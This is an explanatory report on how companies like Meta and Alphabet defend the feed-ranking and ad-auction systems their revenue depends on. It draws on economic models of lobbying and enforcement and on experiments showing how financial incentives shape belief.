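# How organizations come to defend AI systems their revenue depends on

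## What it means for a firm to defend a system it lives on

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, $196 billion of it from advertising. Automated systems place nearly all of those ads. One set of programs selects the posts that each of some 3.6 billion daily users sees. Another selects the ads that appear between the posts and sets what advertisers pay.

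An AI system is revenue-critical if its owner would lose a large share of its income when someone removed or restricted it. Many people want to restrict such systems, including parents, regulators, state attorneys general and competitors. The owners often resist, with help from lobbyists, lawyers, press officers and the engineers who run the software. Some of this resistance is a calculated effort to protect income, and some comes from people who sincerely think the critics are wrong, though their salaries may have influenced that belief. Knowing how the systems earn money is a useful first step in telling these motives apart.

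### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will respond to. On a social network it starts by gathering a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers. A model that has learned from past behaviour then estimates how likely this user is to respond to each post in each of many ways: like it, reply, share it, mute the author. The system multiplies every estimate by a weight, a number that the company has set for that kind of response, and adds up the results. Then it sorts the posts by their totals. With p for each predicted probability and w for its weight:

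score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The social network X released the code of its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a major update to that code, lists the actual weights. X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

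Suppose a user follows a photographer and a political commentator. The user has a 20% chance of liking the photographer's new picture and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the picture scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. The commentator's post has only a 5% chance of a like but a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.225 and ranks above the picture. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the commentator, the post loses 0.234 and drops below the picture. These are all predictions about one user, so the popular reading of the code that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. X then adjusts the totals, for instance by multiplying the score of a stranger's post by 0.75.

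People choose the weights, and platforms change them often, according to *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay about an earlier release of the code. Another essay from the institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, says that companies tune their feeds for longer sessions, more return visits and more engagement, because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. It concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second. X's formula fits that conclusion only loosely. Its heavy penalty for posts that a user might report protects users, but it also protects income, because annoyed users leave.

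### How an auction picks an advertisement

Ad tech is software that auctions advertising space and decides who sees which advertisement. Each time a space opens up in a feed or beside search results, the software runs an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. In the usual design, advertisers state in advance what they would pay for a result, such as a click or a sale. The system multiplies each bid by the probability that the user will respond, then adjusts the resulting score for quality, so advertisements that people tend to hide or complain about do worse. It then shows the advertisement with the highest score.

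Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and a bank bids $5. The system predicts that the user has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe ad and a 0.3% chance of clicking on the bank's. Showing the shoe ad is worth 2 cents and showing the bank's is worth 1.5 cents, so the shop wins with the lower bid. Under one common pricing rule, it pays just enough to beat the bank, or $1.50 a click. A company can also adjust bids to apply its own policies. Meta, for example, makes advertisers it suspects of fraud pay more to win, according to Reuters reporting honoured by the Pulitzer Prizes.

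Better prediction raises the value of the ad space even if nobody changes a bid. If a shoe ad goes to a user with a 2% chance of clicking on it instead of 1%, the shop's $2 bid is worth 4 cents instead of 2. The feed also helps prediction by recording what each person has watched, clicked on and skipped.

### From attention to income

The revenue of an advertising business like Meta's is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. In 2025, Meta showed 12% more ads than the year before and charged 9% more per ad on average, which together raised its ad revenue by 22%. The recommender system mostly affects the number of ads shown, because longer visits leave room for more, while the system that ranks the ads mostly affects their price.

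Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, divides the business in the same way for investors. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li named experiences that engage people and the company's effectiveness at "monetizing that engagement" as the two main drivers of revenue. Engagement here means measured user activity, such as time spent, clicks, comments and return visits. Meta's changes that quarter raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%, and Li credited them with the largest quarterly effect on revenue of any Facebook product launches in two years. In the second half of 2025, Meta also moved advertisements on Facebook towards the users and moments where they would do best, which brought in nearly four times as much extra revenue as showing more advertisements.

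The feed and advertising systems are also merging. Li told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company was building models to recommend posts and advertisements at the same time. A regulator may soon find it hard to change the feed without also changing the advertising.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and now a critic of the company, agrees with the finance chief on this narrow point, and put it more bluntly in court in August 2026. He testified that Meta would make no money from people who stepped away from its product, as reported in Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

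### How much income is at stake

Revenue dependence is the share of its revenue that a firm would lose if a proposed restriction on the system took effect. Firms do not publish that figure, but they do publish their advertising revenue, which sets an upper limit on it. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that Google's parent company files with the US securities regulator, puts advertising at more than 70% of revenue in 2025 and lists this reliance among the risks to the business. Figures in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) show that advertising's share of Meta's revenue did not change in the latest quarter.

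| | Revenue (billions) | Share of the firm's total |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025: advertising | $196.2 | 97.6% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2026: advertising | $63.1 | 97.6% |
| Alphabet, 2025: all advertising | $294.7 | 73.2% |
| – Google Search and other Google properties | $224.5 | 55.7% |
| – YouTube | $40.4 | 10.0% |
| – Google Network (advertisements on other companies' sites and apps) | $29.8 | 7.4% |

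Most proposals would cost far less than the ceiling. A feed that showed posts by date would still carry advertisements, and the loss would depend on how much less time people spent on it. The same firm's dependence can also vary widely from one dispute to another. A court order about the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites concerns at most about 7% of Alphabet's revenue, while a general ban on personal targeting could affect nearly three quarters of it.

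A system's share of revenue can also understate how much a firm depends on it. Meta's apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, while its headset and glasses division lost $19.2 billion, so advertising provided all of the company's profit and covered the division's losses. At Alphabet, advertising's share of revenue has fallen from 77% in 2023 as the cloud business has grown, but advertising revenue rose from $238 billion to $295 billion over the next two years. Whether such a firm has more or less reason to defend its advertising system depends on whether its managers focus on advertising's share of revenue or on the dollar amount.

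A restriction on what the system may do also differs from a penalty, because it lowers income for as long as it lasts. Even a payment as large as the $17 billion that Meta agreed in August 2026 to give US states is a fixed sum.

### Four forms of defence

In this report, a firm defends a system when it spends money or staff time, or risks its reputation, to try to stop others from restricting, replacing or inspecting it. Such efforts give some sign of how much the system is worth to the firm, while a press release that only complains gives almost none.

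Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and regulators, directly or through trade associations and campaign donations. When it succeeds completely, the regulator serves the industry rather than the public, which is called regulatory capture. Litigation includes suits to overturn a law, appeals against a regulator's order and defence against users' claims. In the United States, firms often rely on Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that others supply, and on the constitutional protection of speech. Public relations includes advertising campaigns, press statements, funding for friendly research and well-timed announcements of new safety features.

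Internal rationalization is the process by which staff come to believe that a profitable system is acceptable, whatever the evidence. It fits the definition badly because it requires neither intent nor a budget. It still belongs with the others because it can lead staff to reject a change to a ranking formula in a meeting, years before any regulator hears of the problem. It also means that when a regulator does hear, the firm can send witnesses who believe their own testimony.

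### Disagreement, calculation and shaped belief

A company's spokesperson might tell a legislature that a bill on feeds would threaten free speech. The spokesperson might be right, or at least hold the view for good reasons. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes much the same case. It grants that feeds can do harm, but argues that regulating them too much invites government control over the flow of information. The merits of that argument don't depend on who makes it. Someone who honestly disagrees with the bill would say the same even if the system earned nothing.

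Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable one, and that business models drive designers' choices. Edelson, a computer scientist, thinks that feeds endanger some users but concedes that nobody knows exactly how to make social media safer.

In cases of calculation, the people in charge think the critic may well be right, or have never asked, and they resist because the restriction would cost more than the fight. In cases of shaped belief, a manager sincerely thinks the critic is wrong, but would have concluded otherwise if the financial incentive had been reversed. This looks like honest disagreement, even to the manager, who may have read the same studies as the critic but questioned the unwelcome ones harder.

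A large firm will usually contain all three. In a single meeting, an engineer may disagree on principle, a lawyer may calculate the cost to the firm, and a product manager whose bonus depends on time spent may believe what is convenient. So the question makes more sense for particular people and decisions than for "Meta" or "Google" as a whole. The answer matters because the remedies differ. Good evidence can persuade someone who honestly disagrees, and a big enough penalty can change a calculation. Both probably work less well on someone whose incentives have shaped their beliefs, since that person discounts the evidence and sees the penalty as unjust. In that case, giving the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the system looks more promising.

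### What would tell them apart

The most direct evidence of whether a defense is sincere is what staff knew. If executives accepted a finding of harm in private and denied it in public, they were calculating. If their private and public views matched, they were sincere, but income may still have shaped those views. Some internal papers contain open moral argument. Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, directs readers to two from Facebook, "Is Ranking Good?" and "Distributive Justice at Facebook", and asks how employees dealt with the tension between revenue and their duties to society.

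Such papers reach the public through leaks or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Both routes are selective, because employees leak what seems alarming and plaintiffs' lawyers show the jury the most damaging pages. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents behind Reuters's Pulitzer Prize-winning articles "present a selective view". That is a fair point about any leak from a company of nearly 79,000 people, where somebody will have written down almost every possible opinion of the product. But Meta has the rest of the files and could publish them.

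A firm can explain away one employee's writing more easily than its own test records. Platforms try out changes by A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get an altered version of the product and the company compares them with everyone else. Records of these tests can show whether the firm measured harm or only time spent, and whether it launched changes that reduced both. If a team accepts one test as proof of a revenue gain but requires three before it believes in a harm, that is a sign that revenue has shaped its beliefs. But outsiders learn of few tests, and if the firm never ran an experiment, there are no results to leak.

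Public statements are easy to collect but also easy to stage. They become useful when a firm addresses two audiences, because its statements can be compared. If executives tell investors that better ranking keeps people watching, and then tell a court that ranking hardly affects how long people watch, they have a contradiction to explain. The statements to investors are better evidence, because the law punishes companies for misleading investors. Records of lobbying and legal spending are even weaker evidence of motive than public statements, since a firm that is sure of its innocence may pay the same lobbyists the same fees as one that knows it is guilty.

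The remaining evidence is how the firm acted when its income was not at stake. If a company cites free speech to fight a rule that would cost it money, but accepts a similar rule that would not, free speech was probably not its reason. This comparison separates honest disagreement from the two motives that depend on money, which are calculation and belief shaped by income. The private record can then separate those two. A fair pair of cases is hard to find, though, because products that earn little also tend to have fewer users and attract less criticism. Meta offers hardly anything to compare, since everything other than advertising brought in 2.4% of its revenue in 2025.

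## Economic models of when defence pays

The usual economic theory of lawbreaking leaves out sincere belief. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Applied to a firm whose revenue depends on an AI system, the theory describes the firm's conduct as pure calculation. It is a useful baseline because conduct that departs from it needs another explanation.

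### The compliance choice

Suppose that obeying a rule would cost a firm an amount L in lost income. If the firm ignores the rule, it runs a probability p of having to pay a fine F. A firm that cares only about the average outcome complies when

pF > L

If a rule costs a firm $500 million to follow and the chance of punishment for breaking it is one in ten, the fine must exceed $5 billion to deter the firm. A regulator can also raise the chance of punishment, and Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think this deters more than a heavier penalty. Another option is to raise the fine with each offence, as Taiwan does for fraudulent advertisements.

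The firm can also spend money to reduce its chance of punishment. If spending x on lawyers and lobbyists lowers that chance to p(x), the firm complies only if L is less than the minimum of x + p(x)F. With a fine of $1 billion, a 50% chance of punishment and a compliance cost of $300 million, the expected fine is $500 million, so the firm complies. But if $100 million of legal work would cut the chance to 10%, the expected cost of resisting falls to $200 million, so the firm fights. Delay can be profitable even when the firm is sure to lose. If a rule would cost the firm $2 billion a year, an appeal that delays it for three years saves about $6 billion, minus legal fees.

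Raising the fine for breaking a law doesn't always deter firms more. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, asked why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. In their model, a firm can prepare in advance to cause trouble for a judge or regulator through delay, intimidation or donations to the official's political opponents. If that trouble outweighs what the official gains by enforcing the law, the official doesn't enforce it. A firm will therefore make these preparations when they cost less than the fine.

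The fine therefore has to be big enough to deter violations but too small to be worth fighting. If a safety measure costs a firm $10 million and inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine must exceed $20 million. If fighting the fine costs $50 million, any fine between $20 million and $50 million works. If the firm grows tenfold, the measure costs $100 million and the fine must exceed $200 million, but fighting it still costs $50 million, so no fine works. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American courts, which had coped with small workshops, failed against railroads in roughly this way.

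To make firms take precautions, lawsuits after an accident must impose much larger payments than inspections do. If a $10 million safety measure lowers the risk of an accident from 3% to 1%, a firm will buy it only if an accident would cost it more than $500 million. For this reason Glaeser and Shleifer favoured modest, frequent penalties over huge, rare ones. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to this line of work, objects that firms can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better everywhere. The objection seems right, and Glaeser and Shleifer concede a second weakness, which is that the cost of subverting enforcement stays fixed only while the other side is weak. When two railroad barons, Vanderbilt and Gould, fought over the Erie line, they bid against each other for the New York legislature's support, and the price of winning rose with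 the amount at stake.

### A contest with two sides

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard model of such fights. The firm has a stake V₁ in the outcome and spends x₁, while its opponents have a stake V₂ and spend x₂. The firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Each side chooses the spending that maximizes its expected gain, taking the other side's spending as given.

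An extra dollar from the firm raises its chance of winning by x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². The firm goes on spending until that increase, multiplied by its stake, is worth exactly one dollar, and the opponents do the same:

V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting this back gives the rest:

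firm's chance of winning = V₁/(V₁ + V₂)

firm's spending = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

opponents' spending = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²

| Firm's stake | Opponents' stake | Firm's chance | Firm spends | Opponents spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.89 | 19.8 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.94 | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 22.2 | 11.1 |

If the firm has 100 at stake and its opponent has 25, the firm spends 16, the opponent spends 4, and the firm has a 0.80 chance of winning. In *The theory of contests*, a survey of these models, Corchón also treats this chance as a position between two extremes, so 0.80 could describe a law that ends up four fifths of the way towards what the firm wanted.

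If the firm's stake doubles to 200, its opponents cut their spending from 4 to about 2.5 because their money now buys less, even though they have just as much to gain. When the firm spent 16, the opponents' last dollar bought a dollar's worth of extra chance of winning. When the firm spends 19.8, that dollar buys about 88 cents' worth, so they spend less, until their last dollar again buys a dollar's worth. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same pattern in a more general model. A bigger stake for the favourite makes the favourite spend more and the underdog less, while a bigger stake for the underdog makes both spend more.

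The firm's spending also levels off as its own stake grows. It never exceeds the opponents' stake of 25, because spending that much would already leave them no reason to compete. Doubling the opponents' stake to 50 raises the firm's spending more than doubling its own stake does.

### Scattered opponents

The table treats the opponents as one body with one budget. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups rarely act this way. Suppose that 50 million users would each gain $2 a year from a safer feed, or $100 million in total. Each user would get the safer feed even if they did nothing, and few people would write to a legislator over $2. The firm, by contrast, bears its loss alone and already employs lawyers.

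Corchón shows that a group's size does not affect its total spending in the simplest group version of the contest, where every dollar is equally hard to give. The 50 million users would together spend as much as one user with $2 at stake.

Olson went further and claimed that large groups put in less total effort than small ones. The basic model predicts the opposite if effort gets harder the more a person has already given. A larger group then puts in more in total, though each member puts in less. Corchón credits the economists Esteban and Ray with showing that Olson's claim can hold when the winners must divide the prize, because each member of a small group gets a larger share and may try harder. The smaller group puts in more effort when α + 1 > β, where α runs from 0 for something everyone can share, such as a law, to 1 for money, and β measures how steeply the burden of effort rises.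 A safer feed is something nearly everyone can share, so its α is close to 0. The public's main handicap in a dispute over feeds is therefore probably how little each person stands to gain, and its numbers may even help.

Some groups with more at stake will also stay out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates a formula for contests among any number of parties that each want a different outcome. By this formula, if the firm's stake is 100 and its main opponent's is 25, a third party spends nothing unless its stake is above 20. If the firm's stake doubles, the threshold rises to about 22, so a third party with a stake of 21 would drop out. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier model by Hillman and Riley in which this is one explanation of why so few groups lobby.

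Public officials can solve part of the problem. A state attorney general can sue on behalf of millions of residents and pay the lawyers from taxes, so residents don't have to raise the money themselves. Meta's settlement with US states resulted from this kind of lawsuit.

### Regulation as something worth winning

In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and get it run for their own benefit. A government can keep newcomers out of a market, and the firms already in it can give politicians money and votes in return. Most voters have too little at stake to find out about the arrangement.

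Glaeser and Shleifer think the theory that industries seek their own regulation fits the early twentieth century badly, since the demand for regulation then came from the public and populist politicians. Much of the demand for rules on social media feeds comes from similar groups. But an industry that didn't ask for a law may still help to write it. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe how Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put duties on companies that build products from a general-purpose AI model rather than on the model's developer. They also note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held up the EU's data protection law as a template for AI rules. Some analysts suspected he did so because large companies can comply with that law more easily than small ones. A rule that costs every firm $50 million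 a year would barely affect Google but would bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in revenue. Google's stake in blocking such a rule could even be negative, in which case Google would gain by lobbying for the rule.

### Influence without lobbying

A firm that spends nothing in a contest loses, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that business often gets its way without one. Politicians know that firms may invest less or move elsewhere if a law displeases them, which would hurt growth and jobs. Lindblom called this a "punishing recoil mechanism". A government that expects it may drop a bill before anyone lobbies against it. Political scientists call this structural power. It leaves little evidence, as early critics complained, and they also pointed out that business doesn't always get what it wants. Later research found that this power varies between countries, periods and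 individual firms.

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, doubt that Lindblom's version explains the influence of companies like Google and Facebook, which employed relatively few people and were unlikely to stop investing in their own platforms. They argue that politicians are afraid of the companies' users. Millions of people rely on these services every day, and few legislators want voters to blame them for breaking one. Platforms can also reach their users easily. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, mentions that Google used its services to rally Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

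The contest model can show what such access is worth. If messages to its own users halve what the firm pays for each unit of influence, with stakes still at 100 and 25, its chance of winning rises from 0.80 to 0.89, the same as if its stake had doubled. Its spending falls from 16 to about 10, so judging its influence by its budget would wrongly suggest that it had become weaker.

Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to lose their alliance with users when an issue sets users' interests against the company's, or leads users to think as citizens rather than consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that US and British intelligence agencies had collected data through the big internet companies, and the outrage helped strengthen the EU's draft data protection law. In early 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, 56% of American adults in one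 poll named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, followed by Google at 5%. California soon passed a sweeping privacy law, which went from draft to statute in a week.

These cases fit the theory, but Culpepper and Thelen chose them to illustrate it and say the phenomenon is too recent for a systematic test. The 2018 surveys they cite are also mixed. That year 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online and only 39% wanted the government to do it, so distrust of one company did not turn into general support for regulation.

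### Predictions about defence

The more a firm's revenue depends on an AI system, the more the firm has to lose, so it should fight harder to defend the system and win more often. Alphabet, for instance, should spend far more to stop a general ban on personally targeted advertising than to keep its software for placing advertisements on other companies' sites.

The cost of switching works the same way. If a feed earns 100 and a safer one would earn 90, the firm loses 10 a year by changing. If rebuilding the software costs another 15, the firm has 25 at stake in the first year. Against opponents who also have 25 at stake, it would spend about 6 on defence, compared with 16 if it had no substitute and stood to lose 100. A firm that has already built a workable alternative should therefore give way sooner. Meta's plan to merge its feed and advertising models may make it give way later, by raising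 the cost of switching.

Defence is more profitable and more likely to succeed when opponents are not organized, and the firm spends less on it. When the opponents' stake falls from 50 to 25, the firm's chance of success rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and its spending drops from 22 to 16. Large lobbying budgets are therefore most likely where a firm faces serious resistance. A firm that faces none may hardly need to lobby, and its defence will be hard to see in spending records.

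### Where the assumptions give way

All these formulas treat the firm as one person with one stake, but its managers, lawyers and shareholders stand to lose different things. A shareholder with holdings across the whole stock market may even gain from a rule that hurts the firm, because they also own shares in its rivals. The firm's actions depend on whose view prevails internally, which the formulas don't model.

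These models also leave out what the organization believes. L measures lost income whether or not the critic is right, so even spending that matches the model perfectly is weak evidence that the organization calculated its response.

A larger fine strengthens the incentive to comply, but it also gives the firm more to lose and so more reason to fight. If the money goes to the treasury, the firm's opponents gain nothing extra and the firm becomes more likely to win. If it goes to the people who sue, their stake rises along with the firm's, and once the two stakes are equal each side wins half the time. A government can also reward compliance. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who accept oversight by licensed private bodies should get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A benefit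 b changes the condition for compliance to pF + b > L, and it gives the firm something to lose by fighting. The drawback is that people harmed by such misuse might have nobody to sue.

A firm's losses from a rule depend partly on whether the rule also binds its rivals. If it binds only one platform, users who dislike the result can leave for another, and the firm loses their attention on top of the rule's direct costs. Users have fewer places to go when the rule binds the whole industry. A firm might therefore reasonably fight a rule that applies only to itself but accept the same rule if it applied to everyone.

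Reputation can either increase or reduce defence. A company that campaigns against a popular child-safety law may lose the users who protect it from other laws. If that makes each unit of influence twice as expensive, its chance of winning the original contest falls from 0.80 to 0.67. But as Glaeser and Shleifer point out, a railroad that admitted liability for one accident invited claims over every similar one. Firms may therefore spend more on fighting a small case than the sum in dispute seems to justify.

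Firms spend little on politics, which is the hardest evidence for the contest model to explain. If an industry has $10 billion at stake and its opponents have $2.5 billion, the formula gives $1.6 billion of spending by the industry. According to Culpepper and Thelen, the entire US internet sector spent $50 million on lobbying in 2017. Studies have also often found that political money buys little. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed dozens of studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In about three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. However, votes come late in the legislative process, so these studies would miss a donor's success in getting a clause removed in committee. Donations are also only one kind of political spending.

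Changing one parameter of the model can explain the small budgets. Tullock's general version raises each side's spending to a power ε before comparing the two, and the examples above all set ε at 1. At lower values, money has less effect on the result. If both sides have a stake of 100, each spends 25 when ε is 1 but only 2.5 when ε is 0.1. Firms would then spend little because they expected spending to achieve little. They would also spend little if frightened politicians or loyal users were already protecting them, and lobbying totals alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

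## Experiments on how income shapes belief

Lobbying totals can't show whether a company's staff believe what its lobbyists say, but psychologists and economists have studied a simpler version of that question in the laboratory. Researchers give participants a reason to favour one conclusion, then pay them to be accurate and see whether the bias disappears. Participants who were only pretending should drop the biased answer, while those who believe it will repeat it and lose the money.

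### One lawsuit, two sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident in Texas. An injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they negotiated, each privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. If they failed to settle, the judge's figure applied and both paid legal costs.

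In 47 of the pairs, the students knew their side before they read the file. The motorcyclists' guesses of the judge's award averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In another 47 pairs, the students read the file first and then learned their side. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, and only 6% of the pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same papers and the same money at stake, so most of the gap came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. An engineer who joins a feed team and only then reads the research on feeds is in much the same position as the first group.

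*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this work and a later attempt to remove the bias. When negotiators read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A company could copy this with little effort by having each product team write the best case against its own launch.

The same review covers real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides which nearby districts were comparable to their own, and the unions tended to name districts that paid more. This is weaker evidence of belief than the students' guesses, because negotiators may have given answers that suited their bargaining position.

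### Auditors and other hired judges

Auditors must check a company's accounts impartially, but the company pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

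The difference might be larger in ordinary work, because these auditors had reason to watch for bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But nobody paid them for accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether they believed their own verdicts.

A second experiment tested whether advisers believe their own biased advice. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly students, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first gave public advice. Then each agent privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters and earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of one made by a panel of professors. The professors valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers'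 agents put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had evidently come to believe something close to what they had argued.

The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. So asking staff to declare a conflict of interest, or to correct for one, probably won't remove its effect.

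One of these results counts against the idea that income biases beliefs. In the second experiment, some agents earned more when their side got a better price, some depended on their client for future business, and some received a flat fee. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Even the estimates of agents on a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from the price, favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client mattered more than money.

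If companies work in the same way, staff would defend a minor product about as sincerely as a feed that earns nearly all the revenue. Removing bonuses for time spent would then do little, and changing whom the evaluators report to would be more useful. However, the experiment had only about 19 agents for each type of pay, competing for a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

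### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a profitable choice without believing anything false. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked players to choose how to divide money with a stranger. The player could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or both could get $5. Of the 19 players, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

Another 32 players saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, in which case taking $6 would also give the stranger $5. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among the 16 players for whom taking $6 did hurt the stranger, only 38% chose the equal split.

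Many of the players who split the money equally in the first version must therefore have done so because the harm was visible. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the experiment with each player's choices hidden from the experimenters too, and confirmed the result. That makes it less likely that players were only trying to look good to the experimenters. They may have wanted to keep thinking well of themselves.

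This kind of ignorance makes it hard to judge a company by what its staff knew. An executive who never orders a test of a feed's effects on teenagers can truthfully testify that they know of no harm. A company that cancels such a study, as plaintiffs accuse Meta of having done, keeps its whole staff from learning the result. A court would do better to ask which cheap tests the company decided against, though it should interpret the answer carefully. Research costs money and its results can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might advise against a study even if they expected it to find no harm.

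### Sticking with a bad decision

Managers may also defend a system because they chose it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) is the classic evidence. In it, business students played an executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between them. Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those who saw their division do badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those who saw it do well gave it 46.0%. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

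Later researchers have struggled to repeat Staw's result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, participants put an average of 54% of the money back into a failing choice and 55% into a successful one.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated the original materials into Polish and analysed 365 people. Their participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, whether or not they had chosen it. Staw had asked people to explain their first choice in writing, which might have made them more committed to it, and the Polish study did not. But Armstrong's students did write an explanation, and they showed no escalation either.

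Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for the original study.

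This evidence only weakly supports the idea that a manager will stick with a feed design just because they approved it. Staw's task also gave students too little information to work out the best investment, so even those who escalated may have been acting sensibly.

Managers can also benefit from persisting with something they no longer believe in. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three experiments with 3,888 people in total. In one, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision makers who stuck with a course of action despite poor prospects. A product chief who privately doubts the feed may therefore keep defending it to look dependable, which is hard for outsiders to distinguish from conviction.

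### Bankers who bought houses

All the experiments so far involved small or imaginary sums. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied what industry insiders believed when their own savings were at risk. Average house prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by 2011. Banks helped drive the boom through securitization, which means bundling mortgages and selling investors shares in the payments. Many people later assumed the bankers had known a crash was coming and sold the bundles anyway.

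Cheng and his co-authors took the names of 400 mid-level managers in this business from the attendance list of its largest conference in 2006, then used public records to trace every home the managers had bought or sold. For comparison, they traced the homes of 400 stock analysts, who worked at similar financial firms but didn't cover housebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside property law. A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold their home before 2007, or at least avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006.

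During the boom, the managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy second homes and move to more expensive houses, and their property investments did significantly worse. The pattern was stronger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Managers whose employers' shares did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own homes.

The managers' large bonuses probably don't fully explain their home purchases, since the stock analysts likely had good years too. Cheng and colleagues also found little sign that the managers bought homes cautiously relative to their income, although the income data were rough. Between 2007 and 2009, many of the managers sold homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high pay to last.

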